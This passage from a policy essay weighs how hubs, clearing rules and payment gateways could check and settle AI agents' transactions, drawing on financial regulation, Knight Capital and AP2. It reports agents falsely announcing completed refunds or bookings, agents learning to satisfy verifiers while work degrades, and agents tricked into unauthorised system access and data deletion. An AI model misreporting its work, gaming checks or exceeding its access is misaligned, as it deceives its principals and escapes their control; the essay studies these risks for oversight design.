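Those two figures depend heavily on the invented population of transactions. The sums ranged from $1 to $100,000, with as many transactions between $1 and $10 as between $10,000 and $100,000. This means that 40% of transactions are for less than $100, and together they make up about 0.1% of the money. The 40.7% may therefore reflect little more than the share of simulated transactions that were small. The perfect record also doesn't carry over to this setting. Some defective work got through on the weaker evidence, though a permissive AI judge let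 through about 940 times as much by value.

The code and the models' answers are public, so others can rerun the tests. However, the tests do not show how often real agents fail, or how often honest firms could supply the evidence that RAILS requires.

### AI models as judges

Another study supports the caution about AI judges. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Some ended with an agent announcing a refund or booking that was not in the database. In the airline and retail tasks, these false claims accounted for nearly half of all failures. Advani gave five AI models transcripts of false and genuine successes. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 50%. The best score was 64%, and giving the models the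 full task specification did not improve it. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success.

A simple classifier trained on the words in the conversations found 72% of the false successes when each method could send 10% of conversations to a human, while the best AI judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's alarms were false, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani moved it from airline to retail tasks. A hub that served hauliers, translators and data firms would probably have to retrain it for each trade.

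Other results look more favourable. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), human reviewers agreed with an AI judge's final evaluation in 43 of 50 web tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found 89.3% of 150 sampled judgements accurate. But high overall agreement can hide poor detection of failures when most jobs succeed. In Advani's data, a judge that passed every conversation would have been right 82% of the time while catching none.

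The kinds of mistakes judges make also matter for commerce. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists cases in which judges overlooked a condition such as "cheapest", a date or a quantity. The same kind of mistake would lead a judge to accept a 65-watt charger. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second AI model reviewed the first one's favourable scores and found 143 that the evidence did not support, often because the first had mistaken plausible text for completed work. An agent can also reach the correct outcome while breaking the rules. When *Beyond Task Completion* checked procedure as well as outcome, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%. This supports RAILS's practice of giving separate verdicts on the task and on the rules.

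### Checking the result directly

A hub can avoid many of these errors if it can look at the result itself. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested this on a live data-storage service. Agents built on seven different models had to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program, which the agents could not influence, checked the site every three seconds. By its reckoning, 33 of 56 ordinary attempts succeeded and 23 failed. The researchers then compared four other ways of deciding:

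| Basis for the decision | Failed jobs accepted (of 23) | Successful jobs not accepted (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 21 | 9 |
| No error or service alarm | 14 | 1 |
| AI judge reading the agent's record | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the site when the agent reports | 1 | 0 |

Like the strict models in the RAILS tests, the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided accepting bad work by also rejecting much of the good work. Checking the site once worked almost as well here as checking it continuously, but not when the task was to delete a file from every site. In that task, the single check accepted 9 of 16 failures, because sites can be in different states while a change is still spreading.

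In a second round, the checking program decided when a job was complete and could wait or send the agent back to try again. Of 112 copying jobs, 109 ended in a confirmed copy and three ended unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, even though the researchers had slowed the transfer in half of the jobs. For the two models with metered bills, the extra cost was 5% to 17% of model spending, excluding the storage service.

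This is better evidence than a synthetic test, but it covers two simple tasks in one system. The program checked only the file's size, so a corrupted copy of the right size would have passed. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a related rule, that a written record cannot settle a claim about the state of the world. For the tables, a warehouse worker in Lyon could confirm that forty boxes had arrived, but would need longer to find scratches under the packaging.

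### Which jobs are worth judging

RAILS would adjust its checks to the risk. A small, clearly defined job might need one automatic check and no collateral, while the riskiest would need several verifiers, a human arbiter and full collateral. According to the paper, checking can still cost more than a transaction is worth, and a $5 job does not justify six verifiers. The €2 road report is an even harder case, because the hub might have to buy a second report to learn whether the road was closed, and that would double the price.

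Many larger jobs have no checkable standard. A hub can confirm that a market analysis has twenty pages and cites real sources, but not that it is insightful. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan would rely partly on human reviewers to judge such work. They also warn that agents may learn to produce evidence that satisfies verifiers while the work gets worse. A customer who can easily test the result, for instance by running its own software tests, gains little from a hub's opinion. An outside judge is therefore most useful for a job that is valuable enough to check and has a clear standard, but that the customer cannot easily check alone.

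Someone also has to write the standard the agent is judged against. Orzechowski and colleagues had a human or a separate system set the conditions before the agent began. In ordinary commerce, the agent that places the order may also draft the obligation. If the shopping agent misread the user's request and wrote "65 watts" into the obligation, a 65-watt charger would pass every check even though the user had asked for something else.

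## Standard terms and messages, and how a routing requirement would be written

A hub that judged the tables and the laptop charger would have to read both orders, because each customer wrote its own conditions. A clearinghouse handles far more contracts than anyone could read, so it depends on uniform terms to value and offset them, and to resell them after a default. The resale has to happen within days, and few firms will bid for a contract their lawyers have to study first.

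### How credit default swaps became uniform

Credit default swaps had standard legal definitions from 1999, but until 2009 the way firms priced them made them hard to offset. The two sides set the yearly premium at the market rate on the day they traded. Suppose a firm bought protection on $10 million of a company's debt at 2.37% a year, and a week later sold the same protection at 2.51%. A default could no longer hurt it much, but it still had two contracts, paying $237,000 a year on one and receiving $251,000 on the other. The firm would keep receiving the $14,000 difference each year until the contracts expired or the company defaulted, so valuing that income meant guessing how long it would last.

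In April 2009 dealers and ISDA changed the standard North American contract, in an overhaul that traders called the Big Bang. The yearly premium became either 1% or 5%, whatever the market rate. A single payment at the start makes up the difference:

upfront payment = amount insured × (market rate − fixed premium) × annuity factor

The annuity factor is today's value of $1 a year for as long as the premiums are likely to continue. If it is 4.3 and the fixed premium is 1%, the firm in the example pays $589,100 when it buys protection and receives $649,300 when it sells. The two premiums of $100,000 a year then cancel exactly. A clearinghouse can close both contracts, and the firm keeps the $60,200 difference.

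The overhaul also gave every contract the same period of cover. Before, cover began around the date of the trade, so two swaps bought a week apart covered slightly different events. Cover now starts 60 days before someone requests a ruling on whether a default has occurred, however old the contract is.

The last change was to the payout. A protection buyer used to hand over a defaulted bond and receive its face value, which caused trouble when there was more protection than bonds. Dealers began to hold auctions instead, to set one price for everybody. In October 2008 an auction valued Lehman's bonds at 8.625 cents on the dollar, so sellers of protection paid the remaining 91.375 cents. Firms had to sign up separately for each auction until the 2009 terms made the auction part of every standard contract.

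The industry standardized nearly everything except the price and the choice of borrower. Freight jobs could likewise have a standard definition of delivery and a standard deadline for complaints, with route and price left open. This would make the jobs easier to judge, though they still wouldn't be interchangeable.

### The legal tests for a clearing requirement

Neither the Dodd-Frank Act nor EMIR leaves it to regulators to decide freely which contracts firms must clear. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most derivatives, has to consider:

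- how much of the contract is outstanding, how actively it trades, and whether there are adequate price data
- whether clearinghouses have the rules, capacity and expertise to clear it on the terms that the market already uses
- the effect on systemic risk
- the effect on competition, including clearing fees
- whether the law is reasonably clear about customers' contracts and money if a clearinghouse or a member fails

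In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority looks at how standardised the contract and its processing are, how much and how easily it trades, and whether fair and generally accepted prices are available. When it proposes a starting date, it also considers whether more than one clearinghouse already clears the contract.

The €2 road report would fail most of these tests. It has no generally accepted price, and no established hub has experience handling a data firm's default. Both laws normally start from a contract that some clearinghouse already clears voluntarily, so a lawmaker who followed them would wait for a working hub before requiring anyone to use one.

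In the first US clearing requirement, from 2012, the CFTC listed four classes of interest-rate swap and two classes of credit default swap on indices. It defined each class of interest-rate swap by features such as the currency, the benchmark rate, the range of maturities and the absence of options. A computer can check all of these features before the trade. Commercial firms that use swaps to hedge their business risks can claim an exemption, so a furniture maker protecting itself against higher interest rates would not have to clear its swaps.

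Requirements of this kind have moved much of the market to central clearing. In the early 2020s, clearinghouses cleared roughly three-quarters of interest-rate derivatives and two-thirds of credit default swaps, measured by notional value (the sum on which the payments are calculated). The total keeps growing. The Bank for International Settlements' *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* put the notional value of all over-the-counter derivatives at $846 trillion. A large part of the market still uses neither of the channels that supervisors see best. *Record share of OTC trades eschews interdealer, CCP channels* reports that in June 2024 a record 26.2% of dealers' $727.1 trillion was with neither another reporting dealer nor a clearinghouse.

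Foreign exchange is the main exception, and it resembles agent commerce more closely than interest-rate swaps do. Currency contracts made up $155 trillion of the 2025 total, including $100 trillion in forwards and swaps that mature within a year. These contracts are simple and heavily traded, but in 2012 the US Treasury exempted most of them from the clearing requirement. It reasoned that they are short, that the main danger is that one side may pay and receive nothing in the final exchange, and that the market already had a settlement system to prevent this. Most agent transactions are shorter still, so the same reasoning would favour a hub that releases payment only on delivery over one that guarantees everyone's debts.

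### The US Treasury clearing rule and its exceptions

In December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule to bring much more trading in US government bonds, known as Treasuries, into clearinghouses. It applies to outright purchases and sales from 31 December 2026 and to repo from 30 June 2027, both a year later than the SEC first planned. In a repo, one firm sells Treasuries and agrees to buy them back at a slightly higher price, often the next day, so the deal is in effect a short-term loan secured by the bonds.

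The rule applies to traders indirectly, through clearinghouses, which must require their members to submit all eligible trades and must monitor whether they do (SEC, *Notice of Request for Exemptive Relief*, April 2026). A repo backed by Treasuries is eligible if either party is a member. Outright Treasury trades are eligible in fewer cases, mainly when a member trades with a registered broker or dealer, or when it runs a trading platform and is the counterparty to both buyer and seller. Two firms that are not members can still trade with each other directly.

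A firm can therefore escape the rule by giving up its membership. The Institute of International Bankers, which represents foreign banks in the United States, warned that some might do so. In a letter accompanying the SEC's *Notice of Request for Exemptive Relief* (March 2026), it asked for an exemption for trades between foreign members and foreign clients. It argued that courts in some countries might not enforce the clearinghouse's netting, and that a bank in Singapore lending overnight to a local client might be unable to submit the loan until halfway through its term because the US clearinghouse is closed. It added that clients who disliked the paperwork could buy other governments' bonds instead. The institute's members stood to gain from the exemption, but the problem with opening hours is real.

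The rule exempted loans within a corporate group only if the affiliate was a bank, broker, dealer or futures firm and cleared all its repos with outsiders. The second condition stops a group from trading through an affiliate that doesn't clear and then passing the risk back to the clearinghouse member. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade body, called the conditions too strict. It argued that both affiliates would have to post margin on a loan that gave the group as a whole no new exposure, and that clearing such loans would make the clearinghouse more important to the financial system.

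On 30 October 2026 the SEC granted much of what the two associations had asked for. EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Uyeda, who oversees the transition, describing the relief as "targeted". Affiliates of almost any kind now qualify, except investment companies. Foreign repos are exempt up to a cap, which Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit*, an investment newsletter, sets out. A firm stays within the cap if:

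exempt foreign repo ÷ (cleared repo + exempt foreign repo) < cap

| Period | Cap | Cleared repo needed for each $1 of exempt repo |
|---|---|---|
| From 30 June 2027 | 25% | $3.00 |
| From 1 July 2028 | 20% | $4.00 |
| From 1 July 2029 | 15% | $5.67 |
| After 30 June 2030 | 10% | $9.00 |

A firm with less than $5 billion of such repo is exempt whatever its percentage. Both tests use a daily average over the previous three quarters, so one busy day does not put a firm in breach. The firm must attest its compliance to every clearinghouse it belongs to.

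To encourage more clearing, the SEC left other uncleared trades out of the formula and counted trades that firms clear voluntarily. This works as an incentive, but it favours firms with large cleared businesses. At the 10% cap, a bank that clears $900 billion of repo can keep almost $100 billion of foreign repo outside clearing, while one that clears $90 billion can keep only about $10 billion outside.

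The exceptions cover most uncleared repo. Gayed cites estimates by the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, that about $5 trillion of repo was uncleared. About $3.2 trillion of that was outside the rule because the loan was between affiliates or the collateral was not Treasuries. The rule could move about $1.5 trillion into central clearing. In May 2024, after the SEC had adopted the rule, the office had estimated the uncleared market at only $2.3 trillion, and it found the rest when it began collecting the data directly. A government that wanted to route agent transactions through hubs would probably know even less about the market at the start, which is a good reason to require reporting first.

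Prolonged uncertainty about exceptions also delays preparation. *Asian firms betting on exemptions from UST clearing mandate* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 51% of firms in the Asia-Pacific region had not begun preparing for the rule, because they hoped for relief. Other details are easy to overlook until a deadline approaches. In an August statement published in Markets Media's *SEC Updates on Work Toward Treasury Clearing* (2026), the SEC mentioned new staff guidance that firms may in certain cases trade directly with each other if a clearinghouse is down. How to treat trades that fail to settle was still under discussion.

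A routing requirement for agents would need most of the same clauses. It would have to exempt orders between one company's own agents and stop the company from using an exempt agent to deal with outsiders. If it applied only to a hub's members, hauliers could avoid it by leaving the hub. If it applied to everybody, it would cover a data firm in a country whose courts might not recognise the hub's decisions.

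A routing requirement would also have to define what separates an agent's transaction from a person's, which bond traders have never needed to do. If one click by an employee made an agent's order count as a person's, firms could avoid the rule by having an employee click on every order. A safer test would be whether software chose the supplier or the terms, though a hub could not always tell this from the payment.

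### What agent protocols have in common

The CFTC could define a class of swaps by a few terms because every swap in the class already had those terms. Several agent protocols standardise different parts of a transaction.

| Layer | Protocol | Origin | What it standardises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | MCP and A2A | Anthropic, 2024; Google, 2025 | how an agent calls a tool or another agent |
| Identity | Web Bot Auth drafts | a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | a signature that ties a web request to the operator of the software |
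| Checkout | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, 2025 | basket, address, total price and order status |
| Checkout | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google with Shopify and several retailers, 2026 | checkout, linked customer accounts and order updates |
| Payment | x402 | the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, 2025 | a price and a signed payment inside a web request |
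| Payment | Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, 2026 | a similar exchange, with several ways to pay |

One purchase can use several of these. A shopping agent could reach a shop through MCP, fill its basket through UCP and attach a signed authorisation in the format of AP2, a Google payments protocol.

Control over the protocols also varies. Google and Anthropic have handed A2A and MCP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare announced a foundation for x402. OpenAI and Stripe, which both have a commercial interest in agent shopping, launched ACP as its maintainers and decided what went into it. The IETF, which publishes many of the internet's basic standards, lets anyone take part, but its process is slow. An IETF draft has no official standing and expires after six months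 unless someone renews it. A law that named a draft could soon refer to an expired document, and a law that named ACP would give OpenAI and Stripe some control over what the law means.

All the checkout and payment protocols specify an amount and have some way to show that the buyer agreed to pay it. In x402, the payer signs the payment. ACP can use a payment token that works only at one shop, up to a maximum sum and until a set date. Protocols differ in whom they identify and how. An x402 payment may identify the payer only by the address of a digital wallet, an ACP order includes the buyer's contact details, and a Web Bot Auth signature identifies whoever operates the software. A hub may not be able to tell from any of these which firm is legally responsible for the agent.

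The protocols cover delivery and liability much less fully. In ACP, a shop can mark an order as shipped or fulfilled, but this is the seller's own report, which would rank lowest among the kinds of evidence in RAILS. The shop's terms of sale and returns policy come as web links, so a hub would have to open and interpret the pages to determine who bears the loss. An x402 payment for the road report specifies the price and the recipient but includes no promise that the report is correct.

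An international convention of 1956, known as CMR, solved much of this problem for road haulage. It applies to the lorry from Gdańsk to Lyon and treats goods as lost if they have not arrived 30 days after the agreed deadline. The customer must report visible damage on delivery and hidden damage within seven days. Compensation for lost or damaged goods is capped per kilogram, and compensation for delay cannot normally exceed the price of the transport. A freight agent could refer to these rules in a single field, and a hub could apply several of them automatically. The data firm's trade has no equivalent convention, so the hub would have no such rules to apply to the road report.

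### Does an early standard freeze a bad design?

The obvious objection to a routing requirement is that it would come too soon. Banks traded the first credit default swaps in the mid-1990s, about fifteen years before the industry agreed on fixed premiums. By then, the industry had learned from many disputes which terms mattered. Most of the agent protocols in the table are less than two years old. A law requiring firms to use one of them could preserve that protocol's mistakes, because every firm would have built its systems around it and none could abandon it alone.

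In November 2012, for example, the CFTC defined several classes of swap in its clearing requirement by LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks had been manipulating. The manipulation had become public that summer. The CFTC removed LIBOR from the requirement only in 2022, when the market was already moving to other rates. Trillions of dollars of loans and swaps also depended on LIBOR, so the law was not the main cause of the delay. The case still shows how hard it is to withdraw a standard once enough contracts refer to it, with or without a legal requirement.

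Waiting has a similar risk. The Bundesbank has already seen signs that agent payments are concentrating on a few protocols and platforms. If governments do nothing, a private design may become just as hard to replace, and its owner may have chosen it to keep customers from leaving. It would be better to standardise less. A rule could require every transaction above a certain size to identify a legally responsible firm, state an amount and include proof of authorisation, using any protocol. The rule could also set dates for its own revision, much as the SEC's caps change on a fixed schedule.

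This answers the objection for simple fields such as the amount. It is a weaker answer for delivery and liability, because nobody yet knows which definitions will work for most kinds of agent services. A legal requirement now would mean choosing those definitions largely by guesswork.

### Which transactions a rule could cover now

The existing fields give a hub enough information to check and record many payments, but enough to judge or guarantee the work in only a few trades.

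| Transaction | What a rule could require now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase from an online shop | checks on identity, amount and authorisation | a common way to state what the buyer needs |
| Data at €2 a request | regular reports of totals | a standard for accuracy |
| Computing time | checks on payment, and netting of unpaid bills | a unit that is the same at every supplier |
| Road freight | checks on payment, and release of the fee on delivery | a link between the payment and the transport document |
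| Custom analysis | a record of the payment | an agreed test of whether the work is done |

Shop purchases are the easiest case, because both checkout protocols were designed for them and the amounts are usually known in advance. But the argument for making a hub compulsory is weaker there, because card networks already do many of these checks. Freight needs more work on the messages but has a better legal basis. A haulier that waits weeks for its money also has more to gain.

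For the road report, complying with a rule that applied to every request could cost more than the data. The rule could instead follow the SEC's $5 billion test and exempt firms whose average total over several months is below a threshold. Using a total would also make it harder for firms to avoid the rule by splitting one €1,800 payment into nine hundred payments of €2.

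## Checks before a transaction takes effect

A gateway that checked each payment separately would also fail to catch a €1,800 payment split into nine hundred payments of €2. Stockbrokers face a similar problem, and since 2010 US regulation has specified what they must check before an order reaches an exchange. Brokers make these checks because a clearinghouse usually learns of a trade only after the two sides have made it, which is too late to stop a mistake.

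### The market access rule

Only brokers and other members can send orders directly to a US stock exchange. In the 2000s, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code, without checking them first. Traders called this "naked access". A customer's faulty program could run up huge debts within minutes, and the broker would have had to pay them.

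The SEC ended the practice in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. A broker's systems must now reject an order before it reaches the exchange if:

- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance
- its price or size is out of bounds, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
- it looks like a duplicate of an earlier order
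- it would break a legal restriction, or comes from someone without permission to trade

The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy the software from an independent supplier, but it may not leave customers to run the financial checks on their own orders. The broker must review the system every year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

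### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its software nearly destroyed the company. The SEC described what happened in an October 2013 order.

Knight used a program called a router to break up customers' orders and send the pieces to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent out pieces of an order until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved that counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

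A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the reused setting started Power Peg on the eighth server, and Power Peg kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. Knight's engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, so those began to run Power Peg too.

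In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and made 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it within days.

The 4 million trades covered about 397 million shares, so the average trade was only 100 shares. No limit on the size of a single order would have caught them. The SEC found that Knight had checks at earlier stages but none at the last point before orders left the firm, where a simple comparison of incoming and outgoing orders would have shown the fault. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Staff had to watch a screen that gave no automatic alerts.

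Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also criticised Knight's lack of written procedures for installing code and responding to incidents, and found the chief executive's certification defective. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. This was the SEC's first case under the rule.

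The case supports what the rule requires, but shows that a legal duty to have checks doesn't guarantee that they work. Exclusive control of the checks didn't help either, because Knight was checking its own software.

### A gateway for agents

Financial regulators have begun to recommend similar checks for agents. In June 2026 the FSB opened a consultation on 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI. The draft proposed limiting what agents may do and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a threshold, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In the final version, published on 15 October, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).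 The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and instead warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The practices are voluntary, unlike the market access rule.

One response to the consultation goes into more technical detail. King Yew Choo, in *Response to Consultation*, argues that a gateway should confirm the agent's authority first, then release the payment, and only then let the work start. Choo founded a company with a commercial interest in such controls, and declares this, but most of the proposals come from existing payment systems. Together with the market access rule, they suggest the following procedure:

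1. **Identify the agent.** Check its signature and find the firm that answers for it.
2. **Check the signed authorisation.** The principal must have signed it for this agent, it must still be valid, and it must cover this supplier and this kind of purchase.
3. **Look for a duplicate.** Every request carries a unique key. If the key is already on record, return the earlier result and pay nothing more.
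4. **Check the amount.** Compare it with the limit for a single payment, then with the limits on running totals.
5. **Check the rate.** Compare the number of recent requests with a fixed maximum and with the agent's usual pattern.
6. **Pass, hold or refuse.** Refuse if the identity or authorisation fails, or if the payment would break a fixed limit. Hold for a human if the amount is above the approval threshold or the pattern is unusual. Otherwise, let the payment through.

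If the gateway can't complete a check, it refuses the request. It also refuses a held request that nobody approves in time.

Step 3 checks for duplicate requests, which can occur even when every program is working properly. Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays for a lorry, but the network loses the confirmation. The agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, so it tries again. As King Yew Choo points out, the second request looks legitimate to any check that doesn't test for repeats. The duplicate check should come before the running totals, or the gateway might count a retried payment twice. It won't catch a repeat booking if the agent has lost its record of the first and uses a new key. To catch those, the gateway could hold any request with the same supplier, route and amount as a recent one.

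The agent should also have no way to pay without the gateway, because a compromised buying agent that knows the company's card number can skip the checks. The FSB's draft recommended restricting agents' direct access to payment systems.

### When every payment is within its limit

The furniture maker signs two authorisations for its buying agent, one for freight and one for timber. Each allows up to €2,000 per payment and €10,000 a day. The company also sets a limit of €15,000 a day for everything its agents buy. The gateway applies this test to each total:

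already paid + reserved for payments in progress + new payment ≤ limit

Owing to a fault, the agent keeps booking lorries at €1,800 each, and then starts ordering timber at €1,900 a load.

| Request | Total under that authorisation (limit €10,000) | Company total (limit €15,000) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight, payments 1 to 5 | €9,000 | €9,000 | pass |
| Freight, payment 6 | would be €10,800 | would be €10,800 | refuse |
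| Timber, payments 1 to 3 | €5,700 | €14,700 | pass |
| Timber, payment 4 | would be €7,600 | would be €16,600 | refuse |

Every request is below €2,000, so the single-payment limit blocks none of them. The freight counter blocks the payment for the sixth lorry. The timber counter would have allowed the payment for the fourth load, but the company-wide counter blocks it. Refused payments do not count towards the totals, so the company total is still €9,000 when the timber orders begin.

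The gateway has to check and reserve the money in a single step. Suppose the limit is €10,000, the freight total is €7,200, and two requests for €1,800 arrive at the same moment. If the gateway checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to €9,000, so both pass and the real total is €10,800. If the limit resets at midnight, an agent could also spend €10,000 just before midnight and another €10,000 just after. Counting spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

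UK banks already enforce totals of this kind. Under the UK's Open Banking system, a customer can authorise a payment firm to make Variable Recurring Payments, with a maximum for each payment, a limit for each period and an optional end date. King Yew Choo notes that the bank holding the account refuses any payment outside those terms, and the customer can withdraw consent at any time. An end date is also a useful safeguard for agents, because it stops the agent unless somebody renews the authorisation, even if nobody has noticed a problem and pressed a stop button.

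### AP2's chain of signed authorisations

AP2, the Google payments protocol, already provides part of such a gateway. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. A purchase made while the user is away works like this, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent drafts two authorisations, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. A secure screen shows them to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Both name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
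2. The agent fills a basket at a shop, and the shop signs the basket.
3. The agent signs two further authorisations for this basket and this exact payment. Each includes a code calculated from the signed basket, which stops matching if anyone changes the contents.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details compares the payment with the user's limits. If it fits, the company issues a payment token.
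5. The shop compares the basket with the user's limits on shops and items. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

In AP2, the authorisations from step 1 are called "open mandates" and those from step 3 are called "closed mandates". Either the shop or the company holding the payment details can bring the user back to approve the purchase instead of deciding alone, which corresponds to the gateway's "hold".

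AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires all checks to run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. The screen where the user approves must not rely on an AI model. The shop sees only the limits it needs to check, so it doesn't learn how much the user was willing to spend.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* also defines a budget for repeated payments, and whoever checks a payment must add it to everything already spent under the same authorisation. This would stop the sixth lorry but not the fourth load of timber, because AP2 has no budget that covers several authorisations, though a hub could add one.

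The documentation is also ambiguous about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. It doesn't give a unit for the budget. A gateway that read a budget of 1,000 cents as 1,000 dollars would allow a hundred times the intended spending.

Other gaps would matter more to a hub:

- To prevent double spending, AP2 forbids an agent to present another open authorisation until it learns that the previous attempt failed. This relies on the agent obeying, although AP2 otherwise assumes that the agent may be an attacker.
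- The current version does not cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another. If the buying agent hands the freight booking to a specialist agent, the chain of signatures breaks there.
- One company may perform several roles, or even all of them. The firm that makes the agent could also run the approval screen and check the payments. The market access rule does not let a customer take over the financial checks on its own orders.

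### What a gateway cannot see

An agent can pass every check and still do something its principal would not have wanted, such as buying the 65-watt charger. AP2's signatures do not prevent this, because the agent drafts the limits and the user has to spot any mistake on the approval screen.

Manipulation can pass checks in the same way. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a life insurer tested its agents and found that they could be tricked into trying to enter systems without permission. One tried to delete data files. A gateway could block such attempts if the agent had no other route to those systems. But if someone tricked the furniture maker's agent into choosing an expensive haulier from the approved list, the payment would look normal.

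Sending doubtful cases to a human helps only if that person has enough information to judge them. Design Pty, another respondent to the FSB, complained that the draft recommended human approval without explaining how a firm would create, record and later verify it. AP2's signed approval proves what the person approved, but not whether they read it.

False refusals cost money too. If *p* is the chance that a suspicious payment really is a mistake, *L* the loss if it goes through and *c* the cost of stopping a good payment, refusing is worthwhile when:

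*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

When mistakes are rare, most of the payments a filter stops will be good ones, even if the filter is fairly accurate. As an invented example, suppose a gateway handles 100,000 freight payments a day, each for €1,800, and ten of them are mistakes. It catches nine of the ten but also refuses 1% of the good payments, or about 1,000. Catching the nine mistakes prevents €16,200 in losses, but if each wrongful refusal costs €100 in delays and rebooking, the refusals cost about €100,000.

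The case for blocking a transaction is stronger when one mistake can lead to thousands more. At Knight Capital, the first wrong order was almost harmless, but stopping it would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Checks should therefore automatically block payments that breach a limit on their total or rate, but it may be better to let through a single odd payment for a small sum. The case for blocking is also stronger for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending out a customer list.

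Automatic checks take a fraction of a second, a delay that matters to high-speed traders but hardly to a haulier. Waiting for a human takes much longer. AP2 gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. If the gateway holds the purchase until the user wakes up and approves it, the tickets may be gone. The user could approve a higher threshold in advance, but that gives up some of the protection.

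### Who is responsible

Under the market access rule, the broker is responsible for the checks, no matter who wrote the customer's trading software. With AI agents, one firm may make the agent, another may use it and a third may run the gateway. The AP2 documentation raises the question of whether the user, the agent's developer, the shop or the payment network should be accountable for a bad purchase. AP2's signed records would help establish what each of them saw and approved, but they do not determine who pays.

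Existing law may not settle it either. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body, warns that the federal limit on consumers' liability for unauthorised payments may not apply when an agent pays. The limit generally does not protect people who give their card to someone else, at least until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Giving payment details to an agent could count as doing the same. Foveal Risk Advisory told the FSB that its draft covered how institutions monitor their own agents, but not what happens to a consumer's payment rights. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also counts liability for erroneous payments among the biggest open issues, in remarks quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

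A routing requirement could make the gateway's operator liable for any payment that broke a signed limit, and leave the principal liable for payments within it. The operator would pay for the sixth lorry if it let the booking through. The user would bear the cost of the wrong charger, unless the agent's maker had accepted liability for such mistakes. This division would be clear, but it would give the operator a reason to refuse too many payments, because the operator would pay for a bad booking that it let through, while the furniture maker would bear the cost of a good one that it refused.

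## Cancelling and reversing transactions

A gateway will always miss some mistakes, and someone then has to decide whether to reverse those payments. Most of Knight Capital's accidental trades stood, and Knight bore the loss. Other mistakes have had different outcomes, depending on their size, how soon someone noticed them and whether the money had already been transferred again.

### Rules for trades, card payments and bank transfers

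US stock markets can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, meaning one whose price is so far from the market that someone must have made a mistake. Under *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, a trade outside normal hours must be at least 6% away from the last price if the share is worth more than $50, or 20% if it is worth $25 or less. An official should normally decide within 30 minutes, and the losing side can usually appeal. If false information about a share has distorted several days of trading, FINRA can cancel all the affected trades except those that have already settled, meaning that the shares and the money have changed hands.

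Customers can dispute card payments for much longer, often about four months. In a chargeback, the customer complains to the bank that issued the card. That bank takes the money back from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this, for example with proof of delivery. If the shop has gone bankrupt, its bank usually bears the loss.

Large payments between banks follow the opposite principle, settlement finality. A 1998 EU directive requires each payment system it covers to set a moment after which nobody can revoke a payment order. A bank's bankruptcy does not undo its earlier payments. Before the directive, some countries dated a bankruptcy from midnight at the start of the day, which could cancel everything the bank had paid since then. Another bank might have received €1 billion that morning and passed it on by noon, so taking the money back could have ruined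 that bank too.

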